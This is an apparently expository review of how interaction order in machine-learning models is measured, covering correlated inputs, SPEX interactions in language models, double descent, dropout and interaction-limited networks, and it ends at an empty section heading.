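In *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024) defended the earlier work, some of which was their own. They agreed that plain subtraction is sensitive to noise, but pointed out that most of the original studies had used regression instead. When each site has two possible amino acids, regression gives the same predictions with or without a reference protein, and a simple formula converts between the two sets of coefficients.

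Their example, a protein that works only if it has two particular mutations, has the same form as the example of the safe. Each mutation has its own effect when averaged over all variants, but when effects are measured from the unmutated protein, only the interaction is nonzero. When each site has two options, the reference-based coefficients of the full model are Harsanyi interactions with the reference protein as the baseline.

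The choice of reference explains only part of the dispute. Park and colleagues also fitted an S-shaped curve relating the sum of the effects to the measured function, because the instruments have a limited range. Such a curve can account for variation that would otherwise be attributed to interactions. Dupic and colleagues object to using it when the measurement is a binding energy, which they expect to be roughly additive already.

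They also reject share of variance as the only measure of an interaction's importance. In one antibody dataset, a model with interactions up to order five predicted held-out variants best. Some of its fifth-order coefficients were about 100 times their estimated error, although high-order interactions explained little additional variance. Mean dimension would give such terms little weight, even if they determined which mutations could follow one another.

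Dupic and colleagues suggest choosing the reference to suit the question. An antibody evolves from a particular ancestor, so the relevant effects are those measured from that ancestor. In a population that constantly mixes its genes, averages over many backgrounds are more useful. The same distinction seems to apply to distribution shift. If a shift changes a few inputs of a familiar case, that case is a sensible reference, but if it recombines inputs freely, an average over many combinations is better.

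### Language models

A text of 100 words has 2^100 masked versions, far too many to run, so Zhang and colleagues chose about ten words or phrases from each prompt and masked only those. Depending on the model, 10 to 79 of the roughly 2,000 candidate interactions per sample were strong. The 100 strongest reproduced the outputs on all masked versions almost perfectly, with an R² (share of variance explained) of 0.997.

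A short list of interactions can still include high-order ones, however, and with ten inputs no interaction can exceed order ten. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) assumes there are no extremely high-order interactions as one condition for its theoretical sparsity result, so that result is not evidence that the order is low.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, extended measurement to about 1,000 inputs. Their method masks each input with probability one half and writes the output in the Fourier-Walsh form, where sᵢ is −1 if input i is visible and +1 if it is masked. Order in SPEX is thus functional ANOVA order, but relative to random maskings of one text. If F(T) is the Fourier coefficient of a set T, the Harsanyi interactions follow from

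I(S) = (−2)^|S| Σ F(T)

where the sum runs over every set T that contains S. The multiplier doubles in size with each input in S, so small errors in the coefficients can become large errors in high-order Harsanyi interactions.

SPEX finds the large coefficients without trying every set. It chooses masks so that many coefficients are added into a single sum. If only one coefficient in the sum is large, changing the masks in a planned way flips the sum's sign in a pattern that identifies that coefficient's set. Error-correcting codes use the same principle to recover a message from a noisy signal. SPEX then subtracts the coefficient and searches again. For texts of 467 to 973 words, the main setting needed about 39,000 model calls per text.

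On shorter texts, Kang and colleagues also fitted models limited to a fixed order. The table gives each model's R² on randomly masked inputs. HotpotQA questions require facts from several articles, and DROP questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic on a passage.

| Task | Inputs | Order 1 | Up to order 2 | Up to order 3 | Up to order 4 | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
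| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | – | – | 0.93 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | – | – | 0.58 |

The steps from one order to the next approximate the order distribution. For the shortest reviews, they imply a mean order of about 1.2. For HotpotQA, the part that the fourth-order model explains has a mean order of about 1.9, and the overall mean is higher if higher-order interactions account for the rest. Combining facts seems to require a higher order than judging sentiment, but the comparison is rough because the tasks used different models and units of input.

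Kang and colleagues report that most of the important interactions involve fewer than five inputs, but they configured the decoder for sets of up to about five, so it was unlikely to find larger ones. SPEX reached an R² of 0.71 on reviews of more than 1,000 words and 0.55 on DROP passages of 512 to 1,023 words. The unexplained variance could come from large interactions, or from many small ones too weak to detect individually.

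Some of the interactions were easy to interpret. In a HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the most important third-order interaction joined exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. In a variant of the trolley problem, the trolley rolls away from the people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o mini answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. Using SPEX, Kang and colleagues found that a fourth-order interaction between "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley" pushed the model towards the wrong answer. They suggest that the model had overfitted to the usual puzzle. If so, this was a shortcut of fairly high order, which would be unexpected under the shortcut hypothesis.

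*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of model calls about tenfold by fitting decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and reading the Fourier coefficients off the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough for film reviews and image captions. The method exploits a hierarchy among interactions. When Butler and colleagues removed one input from a strong interaction, the remaining inputs also formed a strong interaction more than 80% of the time. Decision trees learn such nested interactions easily because each split builds on earlier ones.

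Trees did poorly in simulations where fifth-order interactions appeared without interactions among smaller subsets of the same inputs. XOR has this structure, so ProxySPEX may miss purely high-order interactions, which are especially relevant to the brittleness hypothesis. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction based on what the trees fail to explain and reports lower errors than ProxySPEX, including in applications with thousands of inputs.

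## What correlated inputs do to the measurement

The formulas for interaction order given so far assume independent inputs, so they fail when inputs are correlated. For example, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, and large houses tend to have more bedrooms. Statisticians have proposed several corrections, which can give different orders for the same model on the same data. The choice of correction matters most when the correlations are about to change.

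### What breaks

The function x₁ + x₂ has no interaction, but the usual recipe can assign one to such functions when their inputs are correlated, as Owen and Prieur (2016) show in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*. Suppose both inputs are standard Gaussian (normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1) and have a correlation of 0.5. The component for x₁ is the average output given x₁. Given x₁, the other input averages 0.5x₁, so this component is 1.5x₁, and the component for x₂ is 1.5x₂. These add up to 1.5 times the output, so the recipe corrects the excess with an "interaction" of −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. The three components have variances of 2.25, 2.25 and 0.75, which add up to 5.25, but the variance of the output is only 3.

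One could instead define the interaction's variance as the total variance minus the variances of the single-input components. The shares then sum to one, but in this example they are 75%, 75% and −50%, which cannot serve as probabilities.

When two inputs are correlated, fixing one changes the distribution of the other, so components that contain different inputs can be correlated too. *ANOVA-boosting for Random Fourier Features* (2024) notes that a fully orthogonal decomposition is in general impossible to find when inputs are dependent.

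Correlated inputs also distort total indices. Estimating a total index requires replacing an input with a fresh value, and Hahn and colleagues distinguish two ways to draw that value. One, conditional replacement, draws it from the values that are plausible given all the other inputs. If the other inputs determine this one exactly, the fresh value always equals the old one, and the total index is zero however much the model relies on the input. For x₁ + x₂ with correlation r, the two total indices divided by the variance add up to 1 − r. This sum is the "mean dimension", so a correlation of 0.5 gives a mean dimension of 0.5, although no interaction has an order below one.

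Independent replacement draws the fresh value without regard to the other inputs. The index is then zero only if the model ignores the input, so it better tests which inputs the model uses. But the output changes now come from artificial inputs, while the variance they are divided by comes from real ones. For x₁ + x₂ with correlation r, the result is 1/(1 + r), which is 0.67 when r = 0.5. When r = −0.5 it is 2, so a purely additive function appears to consist of pairwise interactions.

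### An interaction that disappears

Even with a sound decomposition, the measured interaction order depends on the correlation between inputs. One example is the product x₁x₂, where the inputs are standard Gaussian with correlation r. The interaction is required to be uncorrelated with every function of x₁ alone and every function of x₂ alone, so it contains nothing that a single input could have explained.

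Subtracting the average output, r, is not enough to meet this requirement. Given x₁, the product averages rx₁², so x₁ alone explains part of it. Suppose the single-input components are a(x₁² − 1) and a(x₂² − 1) for some number a. The interaction is what remains:

x₁x₂ − r − a(x₁² − 1) − a(x₂² − 1)

Given x₁, the average of x₂² − 1 is r²(x₁² − 1). The average of the whole interaction given x₁ is therefore (r − a − ar²)(x₁² − 1), which is zero for every x₁ only if

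a = r / (1 + r²)

The product has a variance of 1 + r², and the two single-input components together have a variance of 4r²/(1 + r²). Their share is

4r² / (1 + r²)²

This share is zero when the inputs are uncorrelated, 64% at a correlation of 0.5 and 99% at 0.9. At a correlation of 1 it is 100%, because the inputs are then equal and x₁x₂ is x₁². The average order falls from 2 to 1.36, then 1.01, then 1, even though the function stays the same. A model that multiplies two inputs can therefore look additive on training data where those inputs are nearly equal, and its measured order will rise if the correlation weakens.

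Correlation does not always have this effect. If two inputs are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, their product stays a pure interaction at any correlation short of ±1. The square of such an input is always 1, so neither input alone helps predict the product.

### Hierarchical orthogonality

The requirement used for the product is a case of hierarchical orthogonality, which requires each component to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller set of its inputs. Components whose input sets do not contain one another, such as those for x₁ and x₂, may be correlated. Stone used this principle in 1994, and Hooker restated it in 2007 as an optimization problem of finding the components that best reproduce the function under this constraint.

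Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, proved that exactly one such decomposition exists for every function with finite variance, under a condition on the input distribution. They also defined a sensitivity index for each component: its variance plus its covariances with the other components, as a share of the total variance. These indices sum to one, but some can be negative. For 3x₁ + x₂ with a correlation of −0.5, x₁ receives 107% of the variance and x₂ receives −7%. Owen and Prieur object that an input with no effect on the function, whose index is zero, would then rank above one that has an effect.

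Negative indices also affect the order distribution. With two inputs, the share at each order cannot be negative, because the interaction is uncorrelated with both single-input components. With three inputs, the first-order component for x₁ can be correlated with the second-order interaction of x₂ and x₃. The share at an order can then be negative, and the "mean" order can fall outside the range from 1 to 3.

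These decompositions are easy to get wrong. Chastaing and colleagues test their estimator on x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with correlated inputs. For comparison, they take the interaction to be x₁x₂ minus its average, which accounts for 22% of the variance. But that term is correlated with x₁², which violates their own requirement. Their estimator returned 17%, and they attribute the gap to estimation error. Subtracting the best-fitting multiples of x₁² and x₂² from the product lowers the calculated share to about 17%, so the estimator was probably right.

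The condition on the inputs is the bigger difficulty. For every way of splitting the inputs into two groups, the joint density must be at least some fixed fraction of what it would be if the groups were independent. This rules out holes, which are combinations that never occur even though each part occurs separately. A training set without waterbirds on land has such a hole. Owen and Prieur point out that the condition fails even for correlated Gaussian inputs. If the correlation is positive, a very high x₁ and a very low x₂ occur together far less often than they would under independence, and the ratio of the two densities approaches zero as the values become more extreme.

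The Gaussian product still has a valid decomposition. *A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures* (Rahman, 2014) gives an explicit polynomial for the pure interaction of two correlated Gaussian inputs, and it matches the one derived above up to a constant factor. The condition guarantees a decomposition for every function, but a particular function can have one even when the condition fails.

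### Weaker conditions and explicit formulas

*Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) replaces the density condition with two others. The first is that no group of inputs may exactly determine another, and the second limits how strongly groups may depend on each other once their shared inputs are accounted for. For two Gaussian inputs, both conditions hold at any correlation short of ±1. They become stricter as inputs are added. For three Gaussian inputs with equal positive correlations, the second condition holds only if the correlations are below one third. Beyond that point a decomposition may still exist, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

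Il Idrissi and colleagues also explain why conditional means fail. The average output given x₁ includes everything x₁ can predict, even effects that belong to x₂. They instead use an oblique projection, which isolates the x₁ component without absorbing contributions from the others. The two methods agree for all functions only if the inputs are independent.

Il Idrissi and colleagues' indices separate the variance of a component (its structural contribution) from its covariances with other components (its correlative contribution). For the Gaussian product at a correlation of 0.5, each input has a structural share of 25.6% and a correlative share of 6.4%, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 36%. They also solve the case of two yes-or-no inputs, which covers the safe with two keys. If each key turns half the time and the turns have a correlation of 0.5, the interaction accounts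 for 20% of the variance, compared with 33% for independent keys. They leave estimation for larger cases as an open problem.

An explicit formula for continuous inputs came later, from Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*. They build each component from simple functions of the form

(product of one polynomial per input) / (joint density of those inputs)

Each function is a product of polynomials, one per input, divided by the density of those inputs. Each polynomial integrates to zero over its input's range. This makes the function uncorrelated with any function of fewer of those inputs. Averaging the product of the two means weighting it by the density, which cancels the density in the denominator. Integrating over the missing input then gives zero, because only that input's polynomial depends on it. One can find the decomposition by regression, fitting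 the model's outputs as a weighted sum of these functions.

The formula requires inputs in a bounded range and a joint density with a positive lower bound and a finite upper bound throughout that range. Gaussian inputs therefore have to be cut off at some value, and the range still can't contain regions where the density is zero. The densities also have to be estimated, and no theory yet describes how errors in those estimates affect the result.

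The number of terms also grows quickly with interaction order. Twelve inputs with five polynomials each give 1,711 terms up to order two and 29,211 up to order three. Ferrere and colleagues stopped at order two or lower in their experiments on six tabular datasets. The fitted components explained between 85% and essentially all of the variance in the predictions of neural networks, tree ensembles and additive models. Most of these models' behavior on familiar data therefore seems to be low-order, although the unexplained part is a mix of higher-order interactions and estimation error.

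Champion, Chastaing and colleagues (2013), in *L2-Boosting on Generalized Hoeffding Decomposition for Dependent Variables Application to Sensitivity Analysis*, estimate the components without a formula for the density. They multiply a simple function of one input by a simple function of another, then use the data to subtract the part that single-input functions can explain. A greedy search adds the most useful terms one at a time. They too describe the procedure only up to pairs. With five functions per input, a small colour picture with 3,072 inputs would already have about 118 million pair terms. These methods can estimate how much of a model is additive, but in practice they cannot estimate the upper part of the order distribution.

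The components are easier to compute when the inputs take a few distinct values. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) obtains them by solving a system of linear equations, which is feasible for up to about 10,000 possible combinations of input values. The method works under any dependence between inputs, even when some combinations never occur, though the decomposition is then not unique.

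The earlier waterbirds example shows why. Without waterbirds on land in the data, a constant, a bird effect and a background effect reproduce the other three scores exactly, without an interaction. Replacing the bird effect with an interaction fits the same scores equally well. Ferrere and colleagues prefer the simplest version, which has no interaction. That is reasonable as a description of the model on its training data. But a model that scores a waterbird on land as 0 and one that scores it as −10 get the same decomposition, even though one of them will misclassify the bird.

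### Shapley effects, rotated inputs and random bits

Owen and Prieur show that Shapley effects are never negative, sum to the output's variance and exist even when some combinations of input values never occur. The value of a group of inputs is the part of the output's variance that the group can predict. An input's Shapley effect is the value it adds when it joins a group, averaged over all the orders in which the inputs could join. Calculating the effects exactly requires the value of every non-empty group, and there are 2^d − 1 of these for d inputs.

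Shapley effects can also give credit to an input that the model ignores. If the function is x₁ and x₂ has a correlation of 0.5 with x₁, x₂ receives 12.5% of the variance because it helps to predict x₁. Owen and Prieur regard such results as sensible for measuring predictive importance. Shapley effects have a more basic drawback for measuring interaction order, because they divide the variance among inputs, not among orders. The inputs play symmetrical roles in both x₁ + x₂ and x₁x₂, so each receives half the variance at any correlation.

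Hahn and colleagues instead change the inputs, using principal component analysis (PCA) to convert pixels into uncorrelated features, each a weighted sum of the pixels. They add a layer to the front of a trained network to convert these features back into pixels. The network's outputs stay the same, but a researcher can now replace one PCA feature at a time. Unlike replacing a single pixel, this preserves the correlations between pixels found in real pictures.

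With this method, Hahn and colleagues estimated mean dimensions of 2.97, 5.55 and 7.91 for three networks (LeNet-5, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-101) trained on CIFAR-10. These values are small for images with 3,072 inputs, but they count interactions among PCA features, each of which can involve every pixel. Switching to PCA features can remove or create interactions. For example, two Gaussian inputs with equal variances and any nonzero correlation have the PCA features u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. The interaction x₁x₂ becomes (u² − v²)/2, which has no interaction between u and v, while x₁² − x₂², which has no interaction between the original inputs, becomes the pure interaction 2uv.

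PCA features are uncorrelated but can still depend on each other in other ways, as Hahn and colleagues acknowledge. Some of their results suggest that this dependence affects the measurement. The average mean dimension they report for individual layers of LeNet-5 goes down to 0.79, but a true mean dimension can't be below 1. Small differences between networks measured this way therefore deserve caution.

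The Boolean mean dimension is unaffected by dependence between inputs because its random inputs are independent, but their distribution is unrelated to the data. Categorical inputs are often encoded with one bit per category, and Ferrere and colleagues warn that this encoding creates fictitious interactions between the bits. If three bits stand for red, green and blue, independent bits will often describe an object that is both red and green, or one that has no colour.

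The table compares the average order that several methods assign to the sum and the product of two standard Gaussian inputs. "All inputs independent" means drawing each input separately from its own distribution, so the original theory applies.

| Method | x₁ + x₂, correlation 0.5 | x₁ + x₂, correlation 0.9 | x₁x₂, correlation 0.5 | x₁x₂, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical orthogonality | 1 | 1 | 1.36 | 1.01 |
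| Conditional replacement | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.21 |
| Independent replacement of one input | 0.67 | 0.53 | 2 | 2 |
| All inputs independent | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PCA features | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Realistic inputs or distinguishable rules

Conditional replacement and hierarchical orthogonality both describe the model on realistic data. This is useful for studying how the model behaves now, since its response to an unrealistic input, such as a studio flat with nine bedrooms, may never matter. But neither method can distinguish two rules that agree on all realistic data.

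Rules that agree only approximately are nearly as hard to tell apart. Compare x₁x₂ with (x₁² + x₂²)/2, which has no interaction. At a training correlation of 0.95, the average squared difference between them is 0.0075, about 0.4% of the product's variance. Hierarchical orthogonality gives both an average order of 1.00 after rounding, so the measurement doesn't show that they will diverge if the correlation disappears. The average squared difference then rises to 3, three times the product's variance. The same problem arises with the shortcuts that correlation makes possible.

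Sampling the inputs independently distinguishes these rules, giving an order of 2 for the product and 1 for the average of squares. A researcher can do this by shuffling each column of a dataset separately, which keeps each input's distribution and removes all dependence between inputs. Il Idrissi and colleagues use the same independent version of the inputs to define what they call pure interaction effects.

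Shuffling the inputs independently can produce combinations that may never occur in practice. Training did not constrain the model's outputs on these combinations, so a flexible network could produce large interactions there that have no effect on any real prediction. A high interaction order on shuffled data may therefore be a false alarm. The problem is severe with thousands of inputs, because an image with independently shuffled pixels looks like noise.

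A compromise is to shuffle groups of inputs. For inputs that come in independent pairs, Chastaing and colleagues first apply the classical decomposition to the pairs, treating each pair as a single input. The same idea works for larger groups, such as all the pixels of a bird and all those of its background. Shuffling these groups yields new combinations of birds and backgrounds but leaves the birds intact. However, this method doesn't count interactions within a group, because it treats the whole group as one input.

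### Matching the reference to the shift

If a shift only changes how common familiar cases are, realistic inputs are the better reference. For example, a hospital may start to see more elderly patients but no new kinds of patient. The researcher can reweight the existing data to the expected proportions and use hierarchical orthogonality, provided its conditions hold and low orders are enough.

Compositional shift calls for independent sampling, at least between the parts that will recombine. The best reference distribution would contain the new combinations in the proportions expected after deployment. When these proportions are unknown, sampling the parts independently is a reasonable substitute, because it can produce every combination of the parts found in the data.

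When a shift affects one particular correlation, such as the link between colour and digit in Colored MNIST, breaking that link is enough. Sampling the colour independently of the digit, without changing the digit's shape, tests the relevant dependence and produces few unrealistic images. However, the developer must know which correlation is unreliable, and with that knowledge could also collect or create training data without it.

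Conditional replacement, independent replacement and shuffling all reuse values already in the data, so none of them covers a single input moving outside its old range. To test that, the researcher would have to choose values beyond the range, and the result would depend on how far beyond it they are.

When the likely shift is unknown, it may help to measure the order on both realistic data and shuffled groups. In the example with a correlation of 0.95, the product has an average order of 1.00 on the original data and 2 after shuffling, while the average of squares stays at 1. A large gap indicates an interaction that is hard to detect on the training data, but it is not necessarily a fault. If the inputs are the length and width of a plot of land (measured from zero) and the target is its area, the model that multiplies them will keep working when the correlation disappears, while the additive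 model will fail.

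## Order, test error and adversarial robustness

Most experiments on the interaction order of neural networks keep the data distribution fixed. They compare a network's interaction order with its error on an ordinary test set or its resistance to small changes in the input. Their results are still relevant to distribution shift, because a network's error on the original distribution often predicts its error on a shifted one.

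Some of these experiments compare networks that happen to differ in order, so any link they find may come from something else that varies between the networks, such as their size. Other experiments change the order deliberately, which gives better evidence that order itself matters.

### Network size

In 2021, Hoyt and Owen pioneered measuring the mean dimension of neural networks. According to Hahn and colleagues, Hoyt and Owen drew the inputs of an image classifier independently from 13 distributions, and the mean dimension was far below the number of inputs under every distribution.

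Hahn and colleagues then compared three networks trained on CIFAR-10, all of which reached zero training error. Test error was 29.55% for LeNet-5 (mean dimension 2.97), 21.58% for DenseNet-121 (5.55) and 19.18% for ResNet-101 (7.91). The network with the highest order was the most accurate, but the networks also differ in design and depth, and either could have raised the order and lowered the error.

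Comparing networks within one family removes some of these differences. Hahn and colleagues trained five versions of ResNet, each named for its number of layers.

| Network | Mean dimension | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 6.14 | 22.43% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.29 | 21.47% |
| ResNet-50 | 7.65 | 20.98% |
| ResNet-101 | 8.06 | 21.19% |
| ResNet-152 | 7.80 | 22.20% |

Within the ResNet family, the link between order and accuracy is weak. ResNet-18 and ResNet-152 have nearly the same error, although their mean dimensions differ by 1.66. The two test errors given for ResNet-101, 19.18% and 21.19%, differ by more than any two errors in the table, so the ranking within the family may be mostly noise.

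The mean dimension also rose during training and then levelled off. LeNet-5 acquired most of its interactions in the first epochs (passes through the training data), and the deeper networks acquired theirs later. Two measurements of the same network can therefore differ simply because one was taken earlier in training.

### Double descent

In classical statistics, test error falls as a model gains parameters, then rises as the model starts to fit noise. In many neural networks, the error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can just fit all its training examples, and falls again as the model grows further. This pattern is called double descent.

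The peak is easiest to understand for a model that adds up N fixed features, each with an adjustable weight. Fitting P examples exactly means solving P equations in N unknowns. When N equals P, there is usually just one solution. If some examples are noisy, that solution may need very large positive and negative weights whose contributions cancel on the training examples but not on other inputs. When N is much larger than P, many solutions exist, and training can find one with small weights.

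Demyanenko and colleagues calculated what happens to the Boolean mean dimension in such a model. Their random feature model is a two-layer network whose first layer has fixed random weights, so that only the second layer learns. A "teacher" labels the examples by the sign of a weighted sum of the inputs. For activation functions symmetrical about the origin, such as tanh, the result simplifies to

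M = 1 + c q / V

where q is the average squared weight in the second layer, V is the variance of the output and c is a constant that depends on the activation function. If the activation is linear, c is zero and the mean dimension is 1. Otherwise the mean dimension is high when the weights are large compared with the output they produce, as happens when large contributions cancel. In the calculation, the Boolean mean dimension peaked at the same model size as the test error.

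Experiments on real images gave the same pattern. Demyanenko and colleagues varied the width of a two-layer network trained on handwritten digits and of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Both the test error and the Boolean mean dimension peaked around the size at which the training error reached zero. The training data had corrupted labels, 20% of them for the digits and 15% for CIFAR-10. Standard training methods can flatten both peaks, and label noise brings them back. With correct labels, a random feature model trained on digits still had a clear peak in mean dimension but only a slight peak in test error.

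The Boolean mean dimension uses random inputs, so computing it requires no data. Demyanenko and colleagues suggest using it to detect overfitting. The peak stayed in the same place when they measured the mean dimension with normally distributed inputs or with values resampled from the training data. But finding the peak requires comparing networks of different sizes. In very large networks, the order falls to a level that depends on the task and the architecture, so a single value is not enough to tell whether a network is near the threshold.

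In another experiment, they kept the network's size fixed and varied its starting point. They first trained a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden units on digits with completely random labels, then trained it for 200 epochs on the correct ones. The longer the first stage, the higher the final test error and Boolean mean dimension. This shows that memorising random labels has lasting effects on both quantities. But because the intervention was on the starting point and not on the order itself, it doesn't show whether the higher order caused the extra errors.

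Demyanenko and colleagues also warn against simply minimizing the order. The teacher is a weighted sum with a mean dimension of exactly 1. When they tuned the penalty on large weights to give the lowest test error at each model size, the test error fell steadily as the model grew, but the order rose to a peak and approached 1 only in extremely wide models. A much stronger penalty lowered the order further but made the predictions worse. The random feature model cannot reproduce the teacher exactly at moderate sizes, and its best approximation includes some interactions that the teacher lacks.

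These results seem to conflict with those of Hahn and colleagues. Demyanenko and colleagues found that larger networks had lower order beyond the threshold. In Hahn and colleagues' first comparison, all the CIFAR-10 networks fitted their training data perfectly, yet the larger ones had higher order. One study varied width and the other mostly depth. They also used different outputs and different reference distributions, with random inputs of plus or minus one in one study and PCA features of real pictures in the other. Any of these differences could explain the conflict, and until someone tests them separately, it isn't safe to generalize that larger networks have higher order.

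### Two phases of learning

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) followed interaction order through training in more detail in *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions*. They trained networks on pictures, sentences and three-dimensional shapes and measured game-theoretic interactions among ten inputs of each example, such as ten patches of a picture. Order here is the number of inputs in an interaction.

Before training, interactions of middle order dominate because middle-sized sets of inputs are the most numerous. For example, ten inputs form 10 sets of one, 252 sets of five and 10 sets of nine. If random weights give every set a random effect of about the same size, the total effect is largest at middle orders.

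In the first phase of training, middle- and high-order interactions fade and low-order ones grow, until the network has almost only low-order interactions. In the second phase, it learns interactions of gradually increasing order. The gap between the loss on test data and the loss on training data is small throughout the first phase and widens soon after the second begins. (The loss is the quantity that training minimizes, and a widening gap is the usual sign of overfitting.)

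The timing is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because Zhang and colleagues placed the boundary between the phases at the epoch when the gap began to grow. They observed that the order distribution changed direction at about that time in all the networks they tested. Test accuracy also kept rising in the second phase. The network was learning both useful and spurious interactions, so stopping as soon as the order began to rise would have given a worse model.

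Mislabelled examples link high order to memorisation more directly. In one experiment in the 2024 study, 0.17% of the training examples were given wrong labels. The networks used interactions of much higher order to classify these examples than to classify the others. This makes sense because a mislabelled picture of a 7 looks like many correctly labelled 7s, so to give it a different label, the network needs a combination of details that few other pictures share.

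If high-order interactions are often memorised details, they should be less likely to reappear in a network trained on other data. Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this by splitting the training pictures of Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 categories, into two halves and training a VGG-16 network on each. They treated the first half as the training set and the second as the test set. An interaction in the first network counted as generalizable if the second network also had it, with a strong effect in the same direction.

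The generalizable share of the interaction effect fell from over 70% at order one to about 33% at order six. After eight epochs, the first network's interactions were mainly of orders one and two, and these already generalized well. Effects that favoured the correct category were also more likely to reappear (42.7%) than those that counted against it (31.6%).

Part of the decline with order may again come from the number of possible interactions at each order. Suppose each network had five strong interactions at every order, chosen at random. With ten inputs, there are 10 possible interactions of order one, so on average half of one network's strong interactions would match another's by chance. There are 210 of order six, so only about 2% would match. On that assumption, one-third agreement at order six is much further above chance than 70% agreement at order one. High-order interactions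 are also harder to reproduce because they magnify small differences between the networks' outputs.

The two networks can also agree and both be wrong. Both halves came from the same dataset, so both networks could learn the same shortcut, and the test would count it as generalizable. The test therefore gives some evidence that high-order interactions are more often noise, but it cannot show that low-order ones are safe when the data change.

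Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, proposed that generalizable interactions weaken steadily as order increases, while non-generalizable ones are strongest at middle orders. To test the second claim, they added random noise to the weights of trained networks and measured how the interactions changed. The changes were largest at middle orders, which also have the most possible sets of input variables. When they fitted a mixture of the two patterns to real networks, the non-generalizable part shrank early in training and grew again during overfitting.

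If this account is right, average order is a crude measure of overfitting, because a network can gain spurious interactions at orders two and three as well as at order six. Cheng and colleagues describe their result as a general trend, so some interactions in the decaying pattern may fail to generalize and some in the other pattern may generalize.

### Dropout

A common training technique, dropout, turns out to limit interaction order. During training it sets each input, or each hidden unit, to zero with some probability p. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, point out that an interaction among k inputs survives only if all k remain, which happens with probability

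(1 − p)^k

The number of possible interactions grows quickly with order. With 25 inputs there are 25 single effects and 2,300 triples, so an unrestrained network has many more ways to fit noise with triples than with single effects. Dropout counteracts this growth because larger sets of inputs are less likely to survive it intact. If p is 0.5, a single input survives half the time, a pair a quarter of the time and a set of four one time in sixteen.

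Lengerich and colleagues prove that input dropout multiplies an interaction's average effect by exactly this probability if the interaction is a product of single-input functions, each equal to zero when its input is zero. More training data does not remove the reduction, because dropout changes the function the network is trained to fit. With dropout on hidden units, the same factor slows learning, but k counts hidden units instead of inputs.

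To test how dropout affects spurious interactions, they trained networks on 1,500 examples with 25 inputs and random targets, so that anything the networks learned was noise. They estimated the functional ANOVA components by fitting shallow decision trees to each network's predictions, then deeper trees to the residuals. Higher dropout rates reduced the total effect and shifted the rest towards lower orders. Two other standard remedies for overfitting, stopping training early and penalizing large weights, did not specifically target high-order interactions. Early stopping worked better with dropout, because dropout delays the learning of high-order interactions and leaves more time to stop before they appear.

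Dropout can also suppress interactions that the task requires. Lengerich and colleagues added k random features to a standard set of newsgroup documents, and a new category that was correct whenever all k features exceeded 0.5. The best dropout rate fell from 0.375 with one added feature to 0.25 with two and 0.125 with three. The new category also became rarer as k grew, which may have contributed to the result. The best rate was zero on New York bicycle hire data, where demand depends on combinations such as the hour and the day of the week.

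### Limiting the maximum order

A more direct way to control order is to build it into the model. In *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, Enouen and Liu first train an ordinary network and measure which of its inputs interact. They consider a larger set of inputs only if enough of the smaller sets inside it interact strongly. They then train a new model, SIAN, that adds up many small networks, each receiving only one selected set. Changing the maximum set size produces a series of models between a purely additive one and a full network.

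The table shows their results on seven datasets. The results for the first five are squared errors, so lower is better. The results for the last two are scores where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Order 1 | Up to order 2 | Up to order 3 | Up to order 5 | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household energy use | 0.718 | 0.763 | 0.808 | 0.801 | 0.945 |
| Bicycle hire | 0.387 | 0.127 | 0.125 | 0.149 | 0.374 |
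| California house prices | 0.378 | 0.302 | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.283 |
| Wine quality | 0.551 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.484 | 0.495 |
| Year of a song | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.821 | 0.791 |
| Hospital deaths | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.844 |
| Higgs boson detection | 0.771 | 0.795 | 0.798 | 0.802 | 0.823 |

The best interaction order depends on the dataset. The additive model predicted household energy use most accurately, and the error rose with each increase in order up to three. For bicycle hire, allowing pairwise interactions cut the error by two thirds, because the effect of the hour differs between working days and weekends. The full network could represent the same interactions, but its error was almost as high as the additive model's.

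The full network was the best of the series only on the song and Higgs boson datasets. These are the two largest, with about 515,000 and 11 million examples, while the others have 32,000 or fewer. This may be because a model needs many examples to tell real high-order interactions from noise.

The models in the series differ in more than order, however. The full network has much larger layers than the small networks inside SIAN, and the selection step removes many low-order interactions too. Other design choices can matter more than the maximum order. On the California data, a model made of decision trees and limited to pairs had an error of 0.222, lower than every model in the table. When Enouen and Liu extended it to triples, its error fell to 0.175.

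### Pushing networks towards low or high order

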